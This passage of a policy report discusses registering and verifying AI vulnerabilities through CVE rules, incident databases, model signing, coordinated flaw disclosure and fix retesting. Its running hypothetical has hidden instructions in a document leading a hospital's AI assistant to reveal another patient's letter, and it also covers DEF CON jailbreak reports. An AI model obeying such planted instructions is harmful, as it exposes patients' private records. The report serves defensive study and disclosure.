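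NVIDIA applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks, arguing that the model behaves as trained and the fault lies with an application that fails to detect or limit hostile requests. NVIDIA supplies AI software, so it has an interest in keeping models out of the record, but its argument is partly right because the software firm's fix works with any model. However, if nine of twelve models resist the same hidden instructions and three do not, a software firm choosing between them would want to know, and it could not find this out from a record limited to applications.

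Under the CVE Program's rules, an authority may not assign or refuse a CVE number solely because of the type of technology involved, including AI. Deciding which AI problems qualify has been harder. When the programme's AI working group surveyed its members on this, the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Board's minutes. In October 2025 the group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft guide for organisations releasing AI products, which covered topics including prompt injection. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

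One existing rule, for products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions, supports that view. If those functions can be used securely, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own identifier; if they can't, one identifier covers all the products. The software firm found a secure way to use the model, so its assistant would qualify for an identifier, as would every other product that gave a model the same freedom, but the model itself probably wouldn't. V-31 would then have a CVE identifier, and V-32 would have only the institution's own number.

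The supplier's policy may also prevent a problem from getting a CVE number. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour, and the company generally assigns no number to problems on its own servers. The CVE rules allow numbers for server problems and include a tag for products offered only as hosted services. But a supplier that sees no need for its customers to act has little reason to publish anything. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes the same gap in cloud computing. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would issue identifiers for critical flaws in their cloud services, but they decide which flaws are critical.

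Hosted models also cause a practical difficulty, because a developer can change one without giving it a new version number, which makes a version range like GitLab's impossible. The CVE rules let a record identify a product by date, and the institution could do the same, with an entry such as "tested October 22, 2026, with these settings". However, scanning tools look for version numbers on the customer's own systems, so they will not detect a model that runs on somebody else's.

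Behaviour that appears in only some runs is even harder to record. CVSS has no field for a probability, so the second analyst had to express it as difficulty. The entry should instead give the number of attempts and failures, as the coordinator's notice did. CVE rules let an authority treat what remains after an incomplete repair either as a new vulnerability or as part of the old one. For a model that its developer retrains every month, the institution should keep the old entry and add the new test results. Otherwise, the number of recorded vulnerabilities would rise each time a partial repair improved the model.

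Some deployments will have no CVE identifiers, however the CVE rules are interpreted. The rules advise against assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in products that have never been publicly available, which would exclude an assistant that a hospital built only for its own staff. The institution therefore needs its own numbering, with a field in each entry for the CVE identifier if there is one.

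### Five existing records compared

Several organisations already keep records that the institution could build on. The table compares five of them.

| Record | Where entries come from | Scope | Checking | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News, research papers and public submissions | Harms and near misses involving AI | The operators filter submissions | Few reports from companies |
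| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Research papers, news and public submissions | AI failures, including security and ethical ones | The operators filter submissions | Very few entries |
| OECD AI incidents monitor | News reports that software finds and sorts | AI incidents of all kinds | Mostly classification by software | Events that no news outlet covered |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | Research papers and news | Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI | Not reproducible from the entry | Very few entries |
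| EU Vulnerability Database | Mainly vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers | Software and hardware | Largely that of the numbering authorities | AI failures that get no CVE identifier |

The collections differ greatly in size. In June 2025, Bieringer and colleagues counted more than 4,500 entries in the OECD monitor, more than 1,000 in the AI Incident Database, 53 in AVID and 31 in the ATLAS case studies. By September 2026, the newest incident in the AI Incident Database was number 1697, though incident numbers don't give an exact total. The ranking mainly reflects how the entries are made, since software can sort thousands of news stories but an expert needs time to describe an attack step by step.

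The same researchers classified none of the four AI records as containing incidents that a reader could reproduce. Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, did contain reproducible incidents. It had more than 1,500 entries, all submitted directly, and linked them to CVE records. But it covers conventional security flaws, and a patient with a stranger's letter would have no reason to go there. AVID has the best links of the five, connecting to the US vulnerability database, MITRE and the AI Incident Database. It would be a sensible model for the institution if it had more entries.

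The reliance on news is a serious limit. In Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database, an Australian doctor used an AI tool to transcribe an appointment, and the tool reportedly added a false claim of illegal drug use to the patient's medical record. The case, which resembles the hospital's, reached the database through a report by the broadcaster ABC. If the patient had only asked the clinic to correct her record, the database would not have included the case. Wei and Heim observe that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society. Those contributors can collect public information, but they have no access to a software firm's logs.

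The EU's cybersecurity agency has run the EU Vulnerability Database since May 2025, and officials say it complements the CVE list. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the database is built around CVE identifiers, so Europe and the United States are unlikely to end up with two incompatible sets of numbers. But an AI failure that gets no CVE identifier will probably be missing from both the CVE list and the EU database.

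### Choosing categories

The five records also sort their entries differently, and no single set of categories would suit both of the institution's registers. CWE classifies the mistake that makes a product vulnerable, ATLAS classifies what the attacker does, and incident databases and the OECD's reporting framework mostly classify the harm. V-31 and V-32 would need codes for the mistake and the attacker's technique, and I-204 would need a code for the loss of privacy.

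The institution should use these existing codes, attaching several to one entry where necessary, and keep the original description because people will revise the categories. The labels affect any statistics compiled from the records. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and attacks on AI itself. A TensorFlow bug and a prompt injection could both count as "AI vulnerabilities", but a hospital would have to respond to them quite differently.

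### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

Records need maintenance to stay useful, and the largest public record of vulnerabilities, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), has fallen badly behind. The NVD copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then add the severity scores and lists of affected products that scanning tools rely on, a step NIST calls enrichment.

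The analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when NIST's contract for the work lapsed. According to the Inspector General's report, NIST awarded a new contract in May and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. That would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, and NIST has never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. The auditors blamed a lack of planning and found that the database had no strategic plan.

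NIST (2026) puts more emphasis on the volume of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The auditors estimated that NIST could not have met its September target even if every analyst had been trained and had worked on nothing else. Both explanations are partly right, because this estimate is evidence that the workload was overwhelming and that nobody had checked whether the target was achievable.

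Since April 15, 2026, NIST has enriched only records that meet its priority criteria. It still lists the others, but marks them as lowest priority. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. It moved backlogged records published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record.

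The auditors found that CISA began to publish its own enrichment data in May 2024, but NIST did not use the data until March 2025 because it first had to change its system to show which agency had supplied each detail. The institution's database should therefore record the source of every field from the start. The auditors also found that NIST's analysts had to complete every field before they could publish a record. In the hospital's case, a similar rule would have kept V-31 unpublished until somebody had agreed on a score.

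The auditors also checked 226 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, and found that NIST had taken longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of them. NIST says that it has always given these priority and that none are in the backlog. Both can be true, because NIST's procedure ranked urgent records without setting a time limit for enriching them. The institution should set a time limit for its own urgent records.

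### What NIST is asking, and the replies

In August 2026, NIST published a request for information on how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* lists seven subjects, including how organisations assess risk and deploy repairs, data standards, and the purpose of the database. NIST asks whether the present identifiers, product names and severity scores are still sufficient, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). Comments are due by October 13. NIST is also developing an AI tool called V-etalon to help enrich the database's records, and revising its scheme for naming products.

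In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system. They argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management. They seem right to look beyond the database, because NIST works from the records it receives, and faster enrichment will not supply a product name that the numbering authority left out.

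The CVE Foundation's *Improving CVE* recommends a directory of numbering authorities and a shared ticketing system that would let anyone involved track a disputed or delayed assignment. The institution could do the same, so that a hospital waiting for a number for a problem in its AI assistant would at least know who was handling the request.

People who run the CVE system disagree about whether it can keep up. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA told a conference in August that the programme "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a member of its board, said at another that she did not think it could. The programme had already given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for six months and requires reproducible evidence and a human check. It may improve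 the quality of records about ordinary software, but it will also produce more of them, and it does not settle which failures of an AI model should get a CVE record.

### Why counts do not measure risk

Forecasts for new CVE records in 2026 range from 50,000 to 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine, compared with 48,171 in 2025. At the CVE Program's forum in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security said that the programme exists to give vulnerabilities names, and that more organisations now look for and report flaws that would once have gone unrecorded. He argued against taking such figures as a sign that software has become more dangerous.

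Most recorded vulnerabilities are not known to have hurt anyone. By the Atlantic Council's count, the NVD held 339,010 vulnerabilities in March 2026, while CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities held 1,551, or fewer than one in 200. The true share is probably higher because some attacks go unnoticed and the catalogue excludes flaws without a CVE identifier. A high damage rating does not show that attackers are exploiting a flaw. In the GitLab record, for example, CISA rates the technical impact as "total" but lists exploitation as "none".

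Counting incidents by the date they were added to a database can misplace them by years. The AI Incident Database added incident 1690 in September 2026, but its source is an October 2022 news story about a police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his wife. The institution should store the dates of the event, the report and the database entry separately.

The institution also needs usage figures from deployers to compare incident counts. Suppose one appointment assistant discloses 10 letters in 20,000 conversations and another discloses 30 in 600,000. The second has three times as many incidents, but a patient who uses the first is ten times as likely to be involved in one. Without the usage figures, the institution would probably warn people about the second assistant instead of the first.

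### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Even with a perfect denominator, an incident rate will be too low if most incidents never reach the institution. The institution can estimate how many are missing by comparing two sources of reports. Suppose that in one year deployers report 120 incidents and users report 80, with 24 incidents in both sets. The institution then has 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents on record.

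Deployers reported 24 of the 80 incidents that users reported, which is 30%. If deployers also reported 30% of all incidents, then their 120 reports are 30% of the total, and the total is 400:

120 × 80 / 24 = 400

The institution would have recorded 176 of an estimated 400 incidents, or 44%, and missed 224. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With an overlap of only 24 incidents, the estimate is imprecise, and chance alone could put the total anywhere between roughly 280 and 520.

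The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a user reporting an incident doesn't change how likely the deployer is to report it. This will often be false, because some incidents are more likely to prompt reports from both. For example, a patient and a hospital are each more likely to report a misplaced letter about a cancer diagnosis than a misplaced appointment reminder. The overlap between the sources is then larger than it would be if they were independent, which makes the estimated total too low and leads the institution to overestimate the share of incidents it receives reports about.

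Suppose the real total is 600, made up of 100 serious incidents and 500 minor ones:

| | Real total | Deployers report | Users report | Both report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| Minor | 500 | 60 | 50 | 6 |
| All | 600 | 120 | 80 | 24 |

The bottom row has the same three report figures as before, so the formula again gives 400. The real coverage is 176 out of 600, or 29%, not 44%. In this example, the institution can correct the error by estimating each group separately, which gives 60 × 30 / 18 = 100 serious incidents and 60 × 50 / 6 = 500 minor ones. In practice, incidents will also differ in ways that nobody has thought to group them by, so the corrected figure may still be too low.

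The estimated total can also be too high. This happens if patients use the institution's form mainly when a hospital has ignored them, because the overlap between the two sets of reports is then too small. Poor matching has the same effect. If staff recognised only 12 of the 24 shared incidents, the formula would give 800, which is another reason to carry the session identifier from one report to the next. Comparing reports also cannot reveal kinds of incident that neither group can notice, such as an assistant silently passing letters to an attacker.

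Aviation shows that high coverage is possible. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. An AI institution should not expect similar coverage in its first years. A bird that hits an aircraft often leaves a dent or remains that a pilot, mechanic or airport worker can find, and all of them know where to report it. An AI error, such as a wrong letter, may be visible on a screen for only ten seconds. The institution should publish its coverage as a range, separately for serious and minor incidents, so that readers do not mistake a rise in reports after a publicity campaign for a rise in failures.

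## Verifying models, reported flaws and fixes

Checking a model's identity, its developer's claims and its repairs takes three very different methods. For example, a model whose file has a valid signature can still follow every instruction hidden in a document.

### Checking that a model is the one its developer released

If the software firm runs the model on its own computers, it can check the files with ordinary cryptography. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different hash. A digital signature shows who vouches for that hash. The developer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

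A model usually comes as several files, and an attacker may need to alter only one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them together. The developer calculates a hash for every file, including the weights and the configuration, lists the hashes and signs the list. The software firm recalculates the hashes from the files it downloaded, compares them with the list and checks the signature. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

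Developers who don't want to guard a signing key for years can use Sigstore. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore ties each signature to an identity the signer has proved by logging in, and keeps both in a log that people consult when they check the signature. This doesn't help anyone trace who received a bad model, because the log does not record where a particular copy came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a signed file uploaded to two download sites has the same signature on both.

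NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue with the OpenSSF format, but a signature protects only those who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that operators still have to set up that check by hand when they load a model onto a server. KServe, a widely used platform for running models, downloads them from cloud storage without verifying them. Somebody who broke into the storage could replace the model, and the server would run the replacement.

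Kliukovkin proposes that the platform make the check itself. An operator could state the expected hash in advance, require a signature from an approved identity, or do both. A firm that checks only signatures could keep running the unrepaired version without noticing, because Developer A's signature on its October model is still valid in November. Requiring the hash of the repaired release would prevent this. Checking during the download adds less than 0.1% to delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards. The design would not stop someone with access to the running server from changing the files after the check, and the KServe community was still reviewing it when Kliukovkin described it.

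### Component lists and hosted models

A firm can compare hashes only if it knows which model it is supposed to have, and the hospital did not know this at first. It could have looked the model up in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. In July 2026 CISA and its partners published new minimum contents for these lists in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. A list that meets them covers every component, including the components of components, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*. It also gives a hash for each component and distinguishes missing information from withheld information, which would stop a supplier from leaving the model's name blank without comment.

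The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies had published extra elements for AI in May. G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) adds these to the general minimum. According to IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*, the entry for a model includes its name, version and hashes, and another part of the list points to databases of known weaknesses. With such a list, the hospital could have named the model on the day the patient complained.

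The G7 elements are voluntary. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on component lists until July 2025, liked many of them but thought many were hard to measure, or even to define consistently across organisations (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will make component lists a compliance matter when it applies in full on December 11, 2027, according to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026).

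Suppliers will have trouble filling in the lists, because the developers of the models they use have often recorded little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Only 29.6% of the labels listed a base model, meaning one the model was built from, and 7.1% listed training datasets. These figures probably overstate the problem for a hospital. A model trained from scratch has no base model to list, and only 7.7% of the models had received a "like", so most are unlikely to end up in a commercial product.

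A signature on the list shows who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is right. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that the new minimum elements stop short of full verification. The same article explains that hosted software is harder to list because one company may build a service and another run it, and because the software changes constantly. A list that correctly named A's model in October could be out of date by mid-November.

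The hash check also fails when A hosts the model, because the software firm never has the files and only A can tell which version answered. An individual draft by Sharif, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force but not a standard, lists the silent substitution of a less capable model among the threats to customers. Its scheme would tie a signing key to a particular copy of a model and sign every output. That might catch an accidental switch, but a provider that wanted to deceive its customers could presumably attach the key to a different model, unless somebody outside the company controlled the process. Until there is something better, the software firm could put the same few hundred test questions to the model every week and ask A for an explanation when the answers change.

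### Testing a developer's safety claims

A claim has to be specific before anyone can test it. "Our model resists prompt injection" is too vague to refute. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) want developers to put measurable statements in their model cards. One of their examples is a malware detector whose developer promises that it will flag at most one harmless file in a thousand and miss at most one malicious file in ten, for any customer with over 100 devices. Developer A could similarly state that its model follows hidden instructions in fewer than one in a thousand documents from a named test set, and say which tools the model had during the test.

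Governments already test some of the most capable models, mainly for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it tests only the models that developers agree to share, sometimes before release. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on agreements with developers, and it is part of NIST, which is not a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024, when the center had a different name, giving it access to their major new models before and after release.

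Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the model complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. The law does not itself require an audit.

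None of this is likely to reach an appointment assistant. A government institute that tests A's model will not see which letters the software firm has let the assistant open, and such settings can matter as much as the model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a public trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens out harmful requests. While processing the reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected the two more permissively than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of simply refusing. That made the system easier to jailbreak, although neither model had changed.

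The institution should therefore test the product people use, with the settings they use, and treat a government's results on the bare model as background. It can ask the software firm for a test copy, as the coordinator did in October. Whether it could demand one depends on its legal powers.

### Deciding whether a reported flaw is real

Every model makes mistakes, so a single bad answer does not establish a flaw, even if nobody disputes that the model gave it. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that one unwanted message got through is of little use to the supplier, but a simple method for getting messages past the filter is worth acting on. They also accept that some failures are intolerable even once. For a hospital, these would surely include a model revealing a stranger's medical letter.

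Coordinated Flaw Disclosure adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure to flaws in AI models. The developer first publishes a more detailed model card than usual, stating what the system is for, how well it should perform, and which known problems the developer will not or cannot fix in the next year. The reporter then submits inputs and outputs, and argues that they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the argument and whether the behaviour is within the declared scope. It can accept the report, reject it or ask for more data. A reporter who disagrees with a rejection can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.

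The panel is most useful when the developer rejects a report on statistical grounds. Suppose A says that the coordinator chose an unusually effective document and that A's model resists nearly all others. The panel could ask for A's test data, decide with A whether the data are too sensitive for the reporter to see, and check the claim in private. Cattell and colleagues expect developers and reporters to settle most cases without the panel.

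The DEF CON event was meant to test the procedure. In a post on AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell says that the paper does not discuss the drawbacks, mostly because nobody had yet tried the process. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had given one example of a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic.

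McGregor and colleagues describe each report as a scientific argument and each judgement as a small peer review. A security engineer at the event began by submitting single prompts that got past the safeguards. The judges introduced awards of $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic ones, but had to stop paying the $50 for jailbreaks because people could mass-produce them. After several conversations with the judges, the engineer learned to demonstrate a general failure and won $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues say the small awards kept him going. Few reporters will get that much coaching, and the hospital's patient should not need any, so the institution's staff would have to turn a patient's single example into a proper test.

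The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so failure rates could be calculated. Twelve failures in 200 attempts is a rate of 6%, but 12 in 20,000 is only 0.06%. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The institution should ask reporters for all their attempts, including those that didn't expose the flaw, and should rerun the test itself when reporters have kept no record.

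The judges came from OLMo's own safety programme and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, while volunteers helped participants make their case. The event is therefore useful evidence about workload, but it shows very little about how an independent panel would behave when a developer resisted it. The setting was also unusually easy, because most participants had similar backgrounds and tried similar attacks. A panel that took reports from the general public would need doctors, lawyers and people who know other countries. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

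### Disputes over what the model card excludes

A developer can avoid the whole procedure by excluding prompt injection in its card. Cattell and colleagues cite a more reasonable exclusion in Microsoft's bounty programme, which left out prompt injections unless they gave access to other users' privileged information. The patient's report would have qualified under that exception.

For uses that the card does not mention, they propose a "common use" clause. Once a use passes a threshold, such as a share of users or number of deployments, the card has to include it and people can report flaws in it. They leave the threshold open. The developer is usually the only party that knows how customers use its model, so the institution would need its usage figures to apply the clause. The panel can also recommend publishing an out-of-scope problem if the harm is serious enough.

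A complaint can also lead to a narrower model card. At DEF CON, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, although the card could be read as supporting that use. The organisers rewrote the card to exclude legal advice. Customers who read the card are now warned, but the model behaves as it did before. The institution's register should record whether a developer closed a flaw by changing the product or its description.

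Sidhpurwala and colleagues build on this proposal for safety hazards. They would standardise the model card and add safety test results, the testing framework used, information about who governs the model, and links to documents such as component lists and audits. They also propose that a neutral committee assign each hazard a Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE) number once the developer acknowledges it. If the developer refused to acknowledge a hazard, the reporter could go to an "adjunct panel". The developer would have to issue a safety advisory for any hazard accepted through this process.

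Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest starting the panel with members of the committee that assigns the numbers. This is practical because few people have the expertise, but it lets the same people handle a case at both stages, although they also say each body should be neutral or represent the main developers and reporters well. The institution could at least bar anyone who worked on a case from hearing the appeal. It should also let its staff give a disputed hazard a provisional number so others can refer to it while the panel decides.

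### How many clean trials a fix needs

In January 2027, a researcher reports that the hidden instructions still work on A's November update if someone moves them into the file's comments. The coordinator tries the new document 200 times on the old test copy of the assistant, which can still open every invented patient's letters. The model discloses a stranger's letter in 12 of the 200 trials (6%).

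Another 200 trials would probably give a slightly different figure. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. Here it runs from about 3.5% to 10.2% (using the Wilson method, which works well for small percentages). With the original document, the same update disclosed a letter in only 2 of 400 runs, and that interval ends at about 1.8%. The two ranges do not overlap, so the researcher has found a more effective attack, not a difference due to chance.

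Developer A releases a second update, and the coordinator sees no disclosures in another 200 trials. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of all 12 disclosures falling in the first 200 of the 400 trials would be about one in 5,000. The update therefore almost certainly helped, but how much of the problem remains is much less clear.

The formula for reproducing a rare flaw also gives a limit on what remains. The coordinator looks for the rate *p* at which the chance of *n* clean trials in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5%, and treats anything higher as implausible:

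*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 200 clean trials, the coordinator can therefore say only that the rate is probably below about 1.5%. That may be acceptable for an accidental failure, but an attacker can keep trying. At a rate of 1.5%, someone who submits 100 such documents has a 78% chance of getting at least one letter. At 0.1%, the chance is still nearly 10%. This is a good reason to want the 3,000 trials and an even better one to keep the software firm's restriction on which letters the assistant can open.

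The coordinator should choose the number of trials before starting. If it could restart after a failure, it would eventually get 200 clean trials from a model that still leaked. One disclosure in 3,000 trials raises the highest plausible rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the coordinator should report the higher figure. The formula also assumes that the model stays the same throughout, so the coordinator needs A's assurance that it will not change the hosted model during the trials.

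Thousands of trials are practical in this case because a computer can score them. Each invented letter can contain a unique code, and a program only has to look for that code in the assistant's answers. Few safety problems can be scored this easily. At DEF CON, automatic scoring confused people more than it helped, and McGregor and colleagues thought that letting participants label outputs by hand would have been the most valuable addition to the software. A clinician might need to read every answer in a test of whether an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, and 3,000 answers at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

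### Why variants can still work

All of these figures are for one document, so they would be just as good if A had trained its model to recognise only that document. The coordinator has already seen a milder form of this problem. The November update nearly stopped the original attack but did much worse when the same instructions were in the file's comments.

Part of Cattell and colleagues' Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposal could make the problem worse. Under the proposal, accepted reports would automatically go into the developer's training and testing data, and the system would repeat the tests periodically because a later version may bring back an old flaw. Both ideas are sensible, but once the developer has trained on a sample, a good result on that sample no longer shows that the repair works more widely.

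The institution could write 60 variants that differ in wording, language, file type and where the instructions are hidden. It would send 30 to the developer and keep the other 30 for the retest. Suppose it then runs each reserved variant 100 times and sees no disclosures. Those 3,000 trials do not support the 0.1% in the table, because they repeat only 30 documents. For the share of variants that work, *n* is 30, so by the same formula, up to about 9.5% of similar variants could still succeed at least occasionally.

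Even that figure depends on future attacks resembling the institution's variants. Attackers try many documents and keep whatever works, so theirs are not a random sample, and they may come up with an approach that nobody at the institution considered. The coordinator can say that a repair withstood a certain set of attacks on a certain date, but not that the model is immune. The coordinator should ask outside researchers for new variants before each retest, and must replace any variant that leaks into the developer's training data.

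### Stating which products are affected

A clinic can make little use of the test results if it cannot tell whether they apply to its own assistant. Software suppliers have begun to use a format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) to state whether a known vulnerability affects a product. Help Net Security explains that an organisation with a component list can match it against these statements to find out quickly whether it has a problem.

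Sidhpurwala and colleagues would have developers issue VEX statements for security flaws in models, and propose an equivalent for safety hazards, Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX). A product would be affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation. The supplier would add a reason, for example that guardrails are in place, that training has removed the behaviour, or that the model is not approved for the use in question. They say that the list of reasons needs more research. Applied to V-32, the register's entry for models that obey instructions in documents, the statements might look like this after the January tests:

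| Product | Status | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's November update | Affected | 12 disclosures in 200 trials with the new document |
| Developer A's second update | Fixed for the tested documents | No disclosures in 200 trials; reserved variants still to come |
| Developer B's updated model | Under investigation | Nobody has tried the new document on it |
| Developer C's model | Affected | 88 disclosures in 400 runs in October; C has issued no statement |
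| The hospital's assistant | Unaffected | It can open only the current patient's letters |

Listing A's second update only as "fixed" would be misleading, so the statement should include the same test details as the register entry. It should also name whoever made it, because a supplier has an interest in declaring its product unaffected. The institution could test some of these claims itself, starting with the products that hold the most sensitive records.

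A statement that the assistant is unaffected can also become false even if the model hasn't changed. If the software firm later lets the assistant open relatives' letters, so that parents can manage their children's appointments, the reason for calling it unaffected no longer holds. The statement should therefore name the restriction it depends on, and the firm should have to renew the statement before changing what the assistant may open.

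## Deciding what information is shared and who may see it

In the hospital's case, the coordinator could test the assistant because the software firm supplied a copy, and the firm could find the hidden instructions because it had kept its logs. Another firm might have refused to help or kept no logs. The institution therefore needs rules about what information each party must keep and supply, and who may see that information.

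### What investigators need and who holds it

An investigator has to work out what the model read, what it did, and what the software around it allowed. No single organisation holds all of that information.

| Information | Who holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | The software firm, and the developer if it hosts the model | The developer changes a hosted model without renaming it |
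| Access route, such as a website or programming interface | The software firm | It rarely does, because contracts and invoices show it |
| Prompts and answers, including the document the model read | The software firm, and perhaps the developer | Either company deletes its copy on schedule, or somebody replaces the document |
| Tool calls, meaning the model's requests to open a file or run a program | The software firm | The firm never recorded them |
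| Permissions | The software firm and the hospital | The next change of settings overwrites them |
| Log of who opened which letter | The hospital | It may list only the assistant's account, not the patient using it |
| People affected | The hospital | Staff can no longer match a session to a patient |

The record of the assistant's old permissions is probably the easiest to lose. The hospital was right to switch off the assistant's access to letters on the day the patient's report arrived, but unless someone had saved the settings first, nobody could later have shown what the assistant had been able to open.

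How long prompts are kept depends mostly on each company's settings and contracts. Suppose Developer A deletes them after 30 days. The coordinator contacted A on October 23, when the session was ten days old. If the software firm had needed five weeks to find the cause instead of one, A would already have deleted its copy. The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the EU has postponed those duties, and the hospital's assistant may never count as high-risk.

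Logs should normally be kept for a fairly short period, with a hold on deletion as soon as somebody reports a problem. This is better than keeping everything for years, because the logs contain patients' details that a thief could take. The hospital would ask the software firm to stop deleting records of the reported session, and the firm would pass the request to the developer. This should happen before triage, since staff can release the hold if a report proves worthless but cannot recover a deleted log.

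### What ordinary monitoring misses

Even a company that keeps all its security logs may lack the evidence it needs. NIST held a workshop on AI incident management on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop report warns that tools for monitoring networks, devices and logins may not detect prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. In the hospital's case, a security team looking for a break-in would have found nothing unusual, because the patient logged in normally, the assistant used its own valid account, and it opened a letter that its settings allowed it to open.

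Participants therefore wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", a record of what happens between the prompt and the final action. For the hospital's assistant, this record would show that it read the document, searched for a letter nobody had asked for, and then displayed the letter. Tool calls are the most reliable part of this evidence. Many models also write out their reasoning, but that text can leave out what actually led to an action, so investigators shouldn't assume it fully explains the action.

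The record matters even more because repeating the session may not reproduce the failure, as in the coordinator's October tests. Someone who tried the document once, saw nothing wrong and had no log of the original session might easily have concluded that the patient was mistaken.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inadequate documentation of deployed systems among its roundtable's findings. A NIST review (2026), based on three workshops and the published literature, found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. Both sources report the views of people who work on the problem, and neither measures how often investigations fail for lack of evidence.

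NIST plans to update its incident response guide to cover AI, and may revise its guides to log management and sharing threat information. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, divides the work on incident response into attacks on AI and harm from misuse or malfunction. The second part would cover an assistant that gave dangerous advice without any attacker. But NIST's guidance does not by itself require a software firm to keep any records, so the hospital has to require this in its contract.

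### Contract terms for the hospital and its suppliers

The companies best able to explain a failure may have no contract with the organisation that suffered it. The workshop's participants observed that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and others may control the technical records and the means of repair, and that buying through an intermediary can limit access to information during an incident. They called for notification clauses, audit rights, commitments to preserve evidence and clear lines of communication. For the hospital, a workable contract with the software firm would require the firm to:

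- name the model and version, and tell the hospital before either changes;
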